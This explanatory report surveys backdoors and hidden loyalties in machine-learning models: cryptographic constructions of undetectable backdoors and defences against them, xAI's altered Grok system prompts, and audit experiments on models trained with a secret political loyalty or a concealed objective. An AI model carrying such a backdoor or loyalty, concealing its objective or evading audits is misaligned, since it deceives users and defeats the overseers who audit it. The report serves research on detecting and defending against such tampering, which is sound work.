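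Anthropic used Mythos 5 to measure what the model could do and Fable 5 to measure what the public would experience, and it promised to note clearly which configuration it had used for each test. But in the first version of the system card, figures in three sections were labelled Mythos when they should have been labelled Fable. The sections covered two programming benchmarks and one on automating office work. Anthropic corrected the labels on 11 June. The results may have been accurate, but for two days anyone relying on the labels would have attributed them to the wrong configuration.

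For dangerous abilities, testing a version that users don't receive can be the right choice. Safeguards may fail, or someone may steal the weights, so a test of the protected product could understate the risk. Anthropic's expert testers in biology and chemistry mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained to help without the usual refusals. Anthropic expected this version to be about as capable as the final one but did not compare them directly. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute tested both the model's abilities and how well the safeguards resisted attempts to break them. Anthropic reported the two kinds of test separately.

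Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September and again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards. A score for the model is therefore incomplete without the name of the configuration, its settings for blocked requests and the date of the test.

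## Backdoors planted by the trainer that no test can find

Anyone could tell Meta's two versions of Maverick apart, because they answered ordinary prompts in different styles. But a company that trains a model can also plant a backdoor, which has no effect on ordinary prompts. Researchers have proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, and that in certain kinds of model they do so even when the tester can read all the weights. Most of the proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions, and the proofs for testers who can read the weights don't cover today's large models as companies train them.

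### The malicious trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the situation that this research starts from. A user who lacks the computing power to train a neural network chooses its design, such as the number and size of its layers, and an outside trainer returns the weights. Because the user doesn't fully trust the trainer, they test the network on labelled examples the trainer hasn't seen and accept it only if it is accurate enough. The trainer has to keep to the design but can otherwise do what it likes, including adding examples to the training data, changing the training settings or writing the weights by hand.

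Gu and colleagues trained a network to recognise US traffic signs and gave it a backdoor triggered by a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The network mistook a stop sign with the sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%, so it would probably have passed the user's test. Retraining the network on Swedish signs did not remove the backdoor, which still reduced accuracy by 25% on average when triggered. AI agents that write software are also vulnerable. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can make them run malicious code.

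A sticker works poorly as a secret trigger because anyone who sees it can copy it. Researchers have built detectors for such backdoors, and others have found ways around those detectors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether the trainer could plant a backdoor that no detector could ever find.

### A bank that outsources its loan model

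In the paper's example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that decides on loans. The bank tests the model on past applications that it held back, and the model does well. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to applicants.

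To say exactly what it would mean for the bank not to notice, the paper compares Snoogle's model with what an honest trainer would have delivered. Let *Train* be the honest training procedure, which produces a model *h*. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms:

- *Backdoor* takes the place of *Train*. It produces a model *h*<sub>bd</sub> and a secret called the backdoor key.
- *Activate* takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a slightly different input *x*′ that gets the opposite answer. With the two answers written as 1 and −1, this means *h*<sub>bd</sub>(*x*′) = −*h*<sub>bd</sub>(*x*).

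The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of model apart. Suppose a test *T* outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then the difference

|P(*T*(*h*<sub>bd</sub>) = 1) − P(*T*(*h*) = 1)|

must be negligible for every efficient *T*. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter *n*, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power. If a test raises the alarm for 3% of honest models, it will therefore raise the alarm for almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones.

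This definition has two main versions. In black-box undetectability, the test has only input-output access to the model, and in white-box undetectability it can also read every weight.

Non-replicability is a separate property. Suppose people can choose as many inputs as they like and receive the altered versions. The backdoor is non-replicable if this doesn't help them produce new altered inputs of their own. Snoogle would want this property because otherwise its customers could start selling altered inputs themselves.

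### A trigger that requires a digital signature

The first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to prove that an update comes from them. Snoogle generates a secret signing key, which it can use to compute a signature for any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check that a signature belongs to a message. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message without the signing key, even after seeing many other signed messages.

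Snoogle divides each input into three parts: the main content *w*, a single bit *y* and a space *σ* with room for a signature. The backdoored model is

*h*<sub>bd</sub>(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)<sup>*y*</sup> if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

To get the answer it wants, Snoogle sets *y* to 0 or 1, signs (*w*, *y*) and writes the signature into *σ*. If the signature is *n* bits long, this changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the input.

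The input has to be long enough to hide these changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a 512-bit signature would alter the lowest bit of at most 0.34% of them. A loan application with a dozen figures would have too few insignificant digits to hold that signature.

The two models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. Extra queries make no practical difference, and neither does having the clean model for comparison. Even a tester who has read the backdoored model's code and knows exactly what kind of input triggers the backdoor can't produce one. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because a signature is valid only for the application that Snoogle signed and a customer can't copy it into someone else's.

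However, if the bank examines the inside of the model, it may find the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network with only four layers can check them, which would make that part less conspicuous, but they don't prove that it would be hidden.

A provider that hosts the model and only lets customers query it doesn't have this problem. It could even leave the weights alone and check for signatures with a few lines of ordinary code in the serving system. The argument about forgery would still apply, regardless of the model's size or how the company trained it. Input-output testing therefore can't rule out a planted backdoor in a hosted language model either.

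### Tampering with the random numbers

In the second construction, Snoogle follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The procedure is a simple one called random Fourier features. It draws random vectors *g*<sub>i</sub> and random numbers *b*<sub>i</sub>, which stay fixed, and uses them to turn each input into a set of cosines. Training then adjusts only the weights *w*<sub>i</sub> that combine the cosines into a decision:

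*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>i</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>i</sub>))).

An honest trainer draws the vectors *g*<sub>i</sub> from a normal distribution. Snoogle picks a secret vector *s*, then draws each *g*<sub>i</sub> so that *g*<sub>i</sub> · *s* is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. If it adds *s* to an input, the angle inside each cosine moves by some number of full turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. If the cosines for an application were 0.8 and −0.3, they become −0.8 and 0.3. The sum also changes sign, which reverses the decision unless the sum was extremely close to zero. Adding *s* changes only a small share of the input's numbers.

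Snoogle's vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of *s*, so cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". To someone who doesn't know the direction, the vectors look like ordinary random ones. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that telling the two apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

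This makes the backdoor white-box undetectable. Anyone with an efficient detector for backdoored models could take a set of vectors of unknown origin, complete the training with them and run the detector on the resulting model. The result would reveal which kind of vectors they were, and so solve the lattice problem. The bank can therefore see the weights, the training data and even the random numbers without learning anything useful.

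This backdoor is easy to copy, though. Anyone who has an application both before and after "cleaning" can subtract one from the other to get *s*, which works on every other application too. If a customer gave *s* to the bank, the bank could prove Snoogle had cheated, because an honest trainer's vectors would practically never all give half-integers.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The backdoor relies on how hard it is to find a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

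### Backdoors in deeper networks

Both of these white-box backdoors are for networks with a single hidden layer. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its results to the next. The networks have to meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the *n* input numbers by a matrix *A* with *m* rows, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The entries of *A* are random draws from a normal distribution, and training leaves them unchanged.
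2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can't turn small differences into very large ones or large differences into very small ones.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The first constraint is fairly natural, because multiplying by a random matrix is an established way to compress data while roughly preserving distances. The second keeps an outsider from looking for weaknesses in the later layers instead.

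To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a random vector *z* whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws each row of *A* so that its product with *z* is almost zero. For example, if the row is (3, 1, 2) and *z* is (1, −1, −1), their product is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. The row's product with the input (10, 20, 30) is 110, and adding *z* changes the input to (11, 19, 29) but leaves the product at 110. If every row's product with *z* is almost zero, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for *x* and *x* + *z*, so the model's outputs are almost the same too.

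Unlike Snoogle, this trainer can't choose the model's answer, but it can change an input with almost no effect on the answer. The change can be larger than one unit per number, because multiples of *z* also have almost no effect on the first layer's results. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such pairs of inputs to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. They also propose a benign use, in which a developer proves that it trained a model by revealing a vector that nobody else could have found.

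The backdoor is hard to detect because an honestly drawn matrix very probably has vectors like *z* as well. The honest trainer doesn't know any of them, and finding one is believed to be infeasible. A tester with unlimited computing power could find such a vector, but this wouldn't show that anybody had planted it. The only trace is that the dishonest trainer's method slightly favours matrices with more of these vectors.

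The main theorem measures this trace by the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, including all their weights. The distance is at most of order √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors, and no test can do better, however much computing power it uses. The theorem also compares how close together the trainer can bring the outputs for two different inputs with how close an efficient outsider can bring them. The trainer does better by a factor of at least about

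2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup> / (*β*√(*nm*)),

where *β* measures how much the later layers can distort distances. The advantage therefore grows exponentially in *n*/*m*.

Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so a tester who is equally likely to get an honest or a backdoored model can guess which it is correctly at most 55% of the time. The trainer's advantage is about 10<sup>27</sup>/*β*.

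This advantage can shrink quickly as layers are added. Such networks commonly use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can multiply *β* by 100. With 13 such layers, the guaranteed advantage in this example falls to about 10, and with 14 it disappears. For the theorem to guarantee anything, deeper networks therefore need much stronger compression or units that shrink negative numbers less.

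The bound on detection is also weaker than cryptographers usually want, since √(*m*/*n*) is small but not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a tester can nearly reach this bound by adding up the squares of the matrix entries, because the total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored matrix. This test reveals little about a single model, but an auditor with thousands of models from the same trainer could combine the evidence.

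The researchers trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Its first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At this size, 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup> is about 8 and √(*nm*) is about 448, so the theorem guarantees no advantage. The backdoor still worked, but the researchers did not calculate how detectable it was. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted vector gave results of about 10<sup>−10</sup>, while the best of three other search methods got no lower than 0.03. The proof of undetectability does not apply to backdoors this strong, though the researchers think efficient tests might still fail to detect them.

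| Backdoor | Models covered | What the tester may use | What it assumes to be hard | Can others copy it from an example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature (2022) | Any classifier | Any feasible number of queries | Forging a signature | No |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | One hidden layer of fixed random features | All weights, with feasible computing | Lattice problems | Yes |
| Random ReLU features (2022) | One hidden layer of fixed random features | All weights, with feasible computing | Finding a sparse pattern in noise | Yes |
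| Compressing first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | All weights, with unlimited computing | Lattice problems, but only to stop others from finding such inputs | Yes |

### How far the proofs reach

An undetectable backdoor may give its owner no advantage over outsiders. Many honestly trained models have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a mistake. The 2022 paper did not examine whether outsiders could find such inputs as easily as Snoogle could with its key. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, outsiders can efficiently do better than the backdoor in the version with random Fourier features. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, so honestly trained models of this type must have the same weakness. Otherwise, the outsiders' attack would distinguish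 them from backdoored models. The bank would then be vulnerable because of the type of model it had ordered, whether or not Snoogle was honest.

The 2026 result avoids this objection but doesn't apply to most ordinary classifiers. A loan model gives thousands of very different applications the same answer, which a bi-Lipschitz network can't do. The Fashion-MNIST network instead produced embeddings, lists of numbers that describe images so that other programs can compare them.

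These results are harder to extend to large language models. Companies usually train all of a network's layers, so the random numbers it started with change. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in those numbers could survive such training, and Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the question by freezing the first layer. Other researchers have constructed white-box undetectable backdoors for some language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that reading it doesn't reveal how it works. These constructions are far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't. The proofs also cover only backdoors triggered by prepared inputs, not secret loyalties, in which a model is generally disposed to favour a particular person or group.

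*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that, in a common type of attack, a trainer that only poisons the data can't achieve the same secrecy. In this type, the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training can teach the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure.

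Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, but did no better than chance when it depended on a random key that made the rule cryptographically hard. The result is reassuring if the attacker is an insider who can add training examples but can't change the weights or the random numbers. It doesn't help against a trainer with full control, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be the hardest thing to get.

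All of the trainer's guarantees, except the undetectability of the 2026 backdoor, depend on assumptions about what is hard to compute. The signature backdoor needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography would fail without them. The lattice assumption is more specific: at least one of two problems has no efficient solution on a quantum computer. One is estimating the length of the shortest step between two lattice points, and the other is finding a full set of short steps. If this assumption were false, testers might be able to detect the backdoor in models that use random Fourier features. The 2026 backdoor would remain just as hard to detect, but outsiders might be able to find inputs as good as the trainer's.

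In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, which have additional algebraic structure. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. The assumption behind the backdoors is about arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack on systems based on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that these systems are secure. CIRG does not discuss backdoors.

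### Verified training and honest random numbers

Even if the bank can't detect a backdoor, it might be able to prevent or disable one. It could ask Snoogle to prove, using cryptographic techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. This would rule out a model with an added signature check. But Snoogle could still plant the random Fourier features backdoor and pass, because it would have run that procedure on that data.

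The bank therefore also has to make sure that the random numbers are really random. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this. The bank can supply the numbers itself, Snoogle can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The bank and Snoogle can also generate a number together in a similar way. Snoogle chooses a number and sends the bank a cryptographic digest that binds it to its choice, the bank announces its own number, and they combine the two. If either party chose at random, the result is random.

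If the random numbers were generated honestly, the networks in the 2026 paper would still have vectors like *z*, but the trainer would be no better at finding them than anyone else. Those numbers would also have to determine the order of the training examples, since changing the order alone can plant behaviour. The parties would have to fix the data before the numbers were generated, so that the trainer couldn't choose it to suit them.

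Proving that training was done correctly takes considerably more computing than the training itself. More fundamentally, such a proof works only if the customer can specify the training procedure and data, and customers often pay for the provider's expertise in choosing these. If a company develops a model by itself and then sells access to it, its customers never agreed on a procedure or data with the company, so they have nothing to check a proof against.

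### Further training and noisy inputs

The bank could also train the model a little more to try to disrupt any backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show how a trainer can make this fail. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change in it would affect the result. If Snoogle puts three copies of the network side by side and outputs the majority answer, changing any single weight affects at most one copy and leaves the majority as it was. Every adjustment is then zero, so the model stays the same however long the bank trains it.

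A bank would probably become suspicious of a model that never learned anything, but the signature backdoor usually survives retraining without this trick. The bank's training examples don't contain valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks them always gives the same result. Training generally leaves that part unchanged, while the rest of the network can learn normally. With random Fourier features, retraining only the final weights doesn't remove the backdoor, because adding *s* flips the sign of every cosine whatever the weights are. Retraining the hidden layer as well might remove it, but the paper leaves this open.

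Another defence is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. This may disable a backdoor that depends on exact details. If noise flips each bit of a 512-bit signature with a probability of 1%, the signature stays intact only about 0.6% of the time. But a trainer who expects the noise can encode the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the model can recover it even if some bits are wrong. The bank could add more noise, but this would make the model less accurate on honest applications. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that noise neutralises backdoors whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. The bank therefore needs to know how large a change Snoogle can make without anyone noticing.

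*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of noise, which is that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for all inputs close to a chosen one. In its example, a tax authority buys a model to flag suspicious returns, but the company that trained it keeps a secret list of people whose returns the model should always pass. Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered versions of a listed person's return doesn't help if all those versions pass too.

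### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper proposes asking the model about inputs far from the suspicious one. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, such as 60, and has the program compute 7 + 60 = 67, then 5 − 60 = 45 (modulo 100), and finally 67 + 45 = 12 (modulo 100). All three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost always right, even if the program gets 7 + 5 wrong.

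Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models whose correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. Suppose the rule is *y* = 2*x* + 1, but the trainer has corrupted the model's answer at *x* = 3. The user asks for the answers at *x* = 5 and *x* = 9, gets 11 and 19, and draws a straight line through the two results. At *x* = 3 the line gives 7, which is correct. For inputs with many numbers, the method picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, chosen so that each point by itself looks like a typical input. The trainer can't have corrupted the answers to many typical inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. The user repeats this and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers have little effect.

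This defence doesn't depend on the trainer's honesty or require access to the weights. The user only has to check first that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled examples. But the defence magnifies the model's ordinary errors. If the model's answers at 5 and 9 had been 11.1 and 18.9, each off by 0.1, the line would have given 7.2 at *x* = 3, an error of 0.2. In the basic method, errors can grow in proportion to the number of values in the input.

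The proofs also apply only when the correct answers follow a simple rule and the user knows how the inputs are distributed. The rule can be close to linear or polynomial, or one of certain other kinds, such as a shallow decision tree. A bank whose loan data followed a linear rule could fit that rule itself with enough labelled examples, so the defence would mainly help a bank with too few examples.

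## Insiders and hidden loyalties: Grok's changed instructions and an audit experiment

A trainer needs considerable skill to plant a cryptographic backdoor, but anyone who can edit a model's system prompt can change its behaviour with a single sentence. In 2025 someone did this at least twice to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Both changes were clumsy, and users soon noticed them. A loyalty trained into the model's weights could be much harder to notice, and researchers have begun to test whether auditors can find one.

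### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025 a user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the system prompt for xAI's newly released Grok 3. According to VentureBeat, the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction didn't work very well, since Walls briefly got Grok to criticise both men.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI's code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reported. The Decoder (2025) wrote that the company removed the instruction once users reported it. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Get Grokked*, Babuschkin argued that the system was "working as it should" and said he was glad xAI kept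 its prompts open.

On 14 May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The fault lasted a few hours. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person got such access or why nobody at the company noticed at first. The Decoder reported that Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and that xAI left it unclear whether the same change was responsible.

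xAI then made three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. The company already had a review process in May, but whoever edited the prompt had got around it.

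xAI did publish the prompts. Outsiders can't easily check the other two promises, because review and monitoring happen inside the company. In July 2025 xAI again reversed changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot had given racist responses, according to The Decoder. That doesn't show that xAI had broken its promise about reviews, since a review can stop an employee who acts alone but not a change that the company approves.

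xAI is the only source for who made the first two changes, and outsiders can't distinguish an employee's unapproved edit from an approved one that the company later regrets. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had wondered since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants interfered with its answers for political reasons, but that Grok often contradicted Musk's views, for instance on immigration, so any interference was far from thorough.

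### What a published prompt lets outsiders check

A published prompt gives the public a dated record of changes. If Grok's answers change the day after the file does, readers have a likely explanation, and they may spot an objectionable instruction before it does much harm. But the file is only a copy, and an employee who can edit the live prompt doesn't have to update it. Even if xAI's servers load the prompt directly from the public file, outsiders have to take the company's word for that.

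Users can ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions, as Walls did. Futurism did the same after the February incident and found that the instruction about Musk and Trump was gone. The chatbot's answer is weak evidence, because a model may leave out some of its instructions or make up plausible ones.

Outsiders can run a better check if the company also sells access to the same model and lets customers write the system prompt. They can give that model the published prompt, ask it and the company's own version the same questions, and compare the answers using the statistical tests that researchers developed for checking hosts. An instruction like the one in May would show up after a few questions because it affected answers on unrelated subjects, but the February instruction would show up only if someone asked about misinformation.

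Confirming that the published prompt matches the live one would not show what was trained into the model's weights. Someone could train the model to favor Musk without mentioning him in the prompt.

### Secret loyalties and who might plant them

A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal, while appearing to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. For example, a backdoored coding model might insert a particular flaw whenever it sees a certain string of characters. One with a secret loyalty might notice that it is working for a competitor of its principal and choose whichever flaw would do the most damage there. The person who planted the loyalty wouldn't have to foresee the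 situation or supply a trigger.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider plain political bias less worrying than a simple backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, because it shows up consistently and an evaluator can find it by asking about politics many times. A model with a sophisticated loyalty would plan on its principal's behalf and adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. They argue that the same kind of tampering could produce either a simple backdoor or such a loyalty, depending mainly on how capable the model is. They judged that models were not yet capable enough for the sophisticated version but might soon be.

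The threat model comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems take over their work, a leader may need only the systems' obedience. A head of state could demand that obedience openly. The head of an AI company, or a few insiders, could instead build a hidden loyalty into the systems during development, and governments and armed forces might then adopt them without knowing about it.

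Banerjee and Aarne consider executives a special case among insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls, describe unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers lack this authority, but they handle training data and weights directly and attract less attention. Prosecution could in principle deter insiders, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case testing whether the main US computer crime law applies to employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

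*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. It recommends that companies report on their defences to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. A company that published its access controls would run this risk, but xAI could publish its prompts without it.

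### An audit of models with a planted loyalty

Lamerton and Roger trained three versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be loyal to a real politician, whom they don't name. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user, even to commit violence. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants. The researchers call this a narrow loyalty because it appears only in one kind of situation.

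For each model, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of 200 matching conversations. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations in which the user wasn't extreme, and in at most 1% of those in which an extreme user supported a different politician. On everyday requests, the models' word choices were almost the same as before. An auditor with a copy of the original weights could still have shown that someone had changed the model, but harmless extra training would have left similar evidence.

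The researchers then audited the models by input-output testing, with five levels of prior knowledge. They used five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties;
- writing the beginning of the model's answer, so that it had to continue an apparent confession;
- doing the same with what looked like the model's private notes;
- dropping the chat format and having the model continue a plain text;
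- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

For each technique, the researchers wrote ten prompts and collected three answers to each, for a total of 30 answers per technique and 150 per model at each level. An AI judge picked out suspicious answers, which the researchers then checked by hand.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
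|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| 2 | The objective may be a loyalty to someone | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the situation that activates the loyalty | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 7 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 9 of 150 |
| 5 | Both the situation and the name | 7 of 150 | 20 of 150 | 25 of 150 |

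Knowing the situation but not the name didn't help the auditor. Once the auditor knew the name, success rates ranged from 0% to 17% depending on the technique and the model, and direct questions worked best overall. The same tests on the three original models produced no confirmed detections at any level.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that audits a model by holding long conversations with it. They ran 20 audits per model at each level. At the first four levels, Petri's scores for the loyal models were close to those for the originals. At level 5, they saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the loyal models' conversations. But the original model with 1.5 billion weights also looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, more often than the version they had trained. It was probably just going along with extreme users, whoever stood to benefit.

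Trying other names is one way to tell a loyalty from general compliance. When the researchers repeated the level 5 tests with four other politicians, the 7-billion-parameter model gave revealing answers 18% of the time for its real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. Someone who knew neither the principal nor the situation would have to test combinations of the two. Testing 50 possible principals in 40 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations.

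### How much the zeros show

Thirty answers are too few to rule out a modest success rate. When none of the 30 succeeds, Lamerton and Roger's 95% confidence interval extends to 11%. For all five techniques together, the upper limit is about 2.5% if the 150 answers are independent. Three answers to the same prompt are probably correlated, however, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The low rates at level 4 understate an auditor's chances, because they describe single answers and an auditor can ask repeatedly. If a direct question works one time in six, as it did on the 7-billion-parameter model, 30 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one revealing answer. Auditors may also have a good idea of whose name to try. In Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, the most likely principals are the head of the company, a few of its senior staff or a head of state.

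Recognising a revealing answer is harder. Models under pressure often invent secret loyalties to satisfy the questioner, and 35 of the 106 answers that the AI judge flagged across all the models were false alarms. The researchers could discard these because they knew the real loyalty, which a real auditor would not know. But they counted an answer only if it identified the right politician, situation and behaviour. An auditor who got two of the three might well investigate further, so some of the scores of zero may leave out useful clues.

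The experiment covered a single loyalty in models far smaller than the best ones of 2026. The loyalty was also somewhat unreliable, appearing less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own, and a behaviour that rarely appears is harder to catch. A model that subtly slanted its policy advice would behave quite differently from one that incited extremists. Its loyalty might show more often or be harder to tell from ordinary bias. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape every test, but nobody has proved this for secret loyalties.

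### Looking at the training data

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, mixing the planted conversations with ordinary ones so that they made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of matching conversations, but even an auditor who knew the politician's name got a revealing answer no more than 3% of the time, whichever technique they used.

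The researchers then drew 100 conversations at random from each dataset and had another AI model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor missed perhaps half or more of the planted conversations, but an auditor needs to find only one to start an investigation. A person could read the few flagged conversations in minutes. In a larger sample, the same politician would appear repeatedly in the flagged conversations, which would suggest who the principal was.

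A sample of 100 is enough only if planted examples are fairly common. If they make up one in 10,000, a sample that size has about a 1% chance of containing any, and the monitor would have to rate the entire dataset. Instilling a narrow loyalty seems to take many examples. Lamerton and Roger used tens of thousands, whereas a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase took fewer than a thousand under the same conditions. But subtler methods may need no suspicious examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned data even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

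Monitoring also works only on the data that the company actually trained on. An honest company can log every dataset as it enters training, so that an employee can't delete the evidence later. It can also sign each saved copy of the weights, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend as a defence against an insider who swaps in a different model. But a dishonest company can choose which data to give an outside auditor. Data monitoring therefore protects a company from its employees much better than it protects the public from the company. Even within the company, it may not stop an executive who can switch off the logging.

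### What auditors found with different kinds of access

Other researchers have tested auditors in "auditing games", in which one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In the best-known one, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever a faulty scoring system would reward, even if users would dislike it, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

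Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents won 42% of the time. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and software for interpreting the model's internal computations. These results support Casper and colleagues' argument that input-output access isn't enough. There were only four human teams, though, so differences in skill or luck could also have affected their results.

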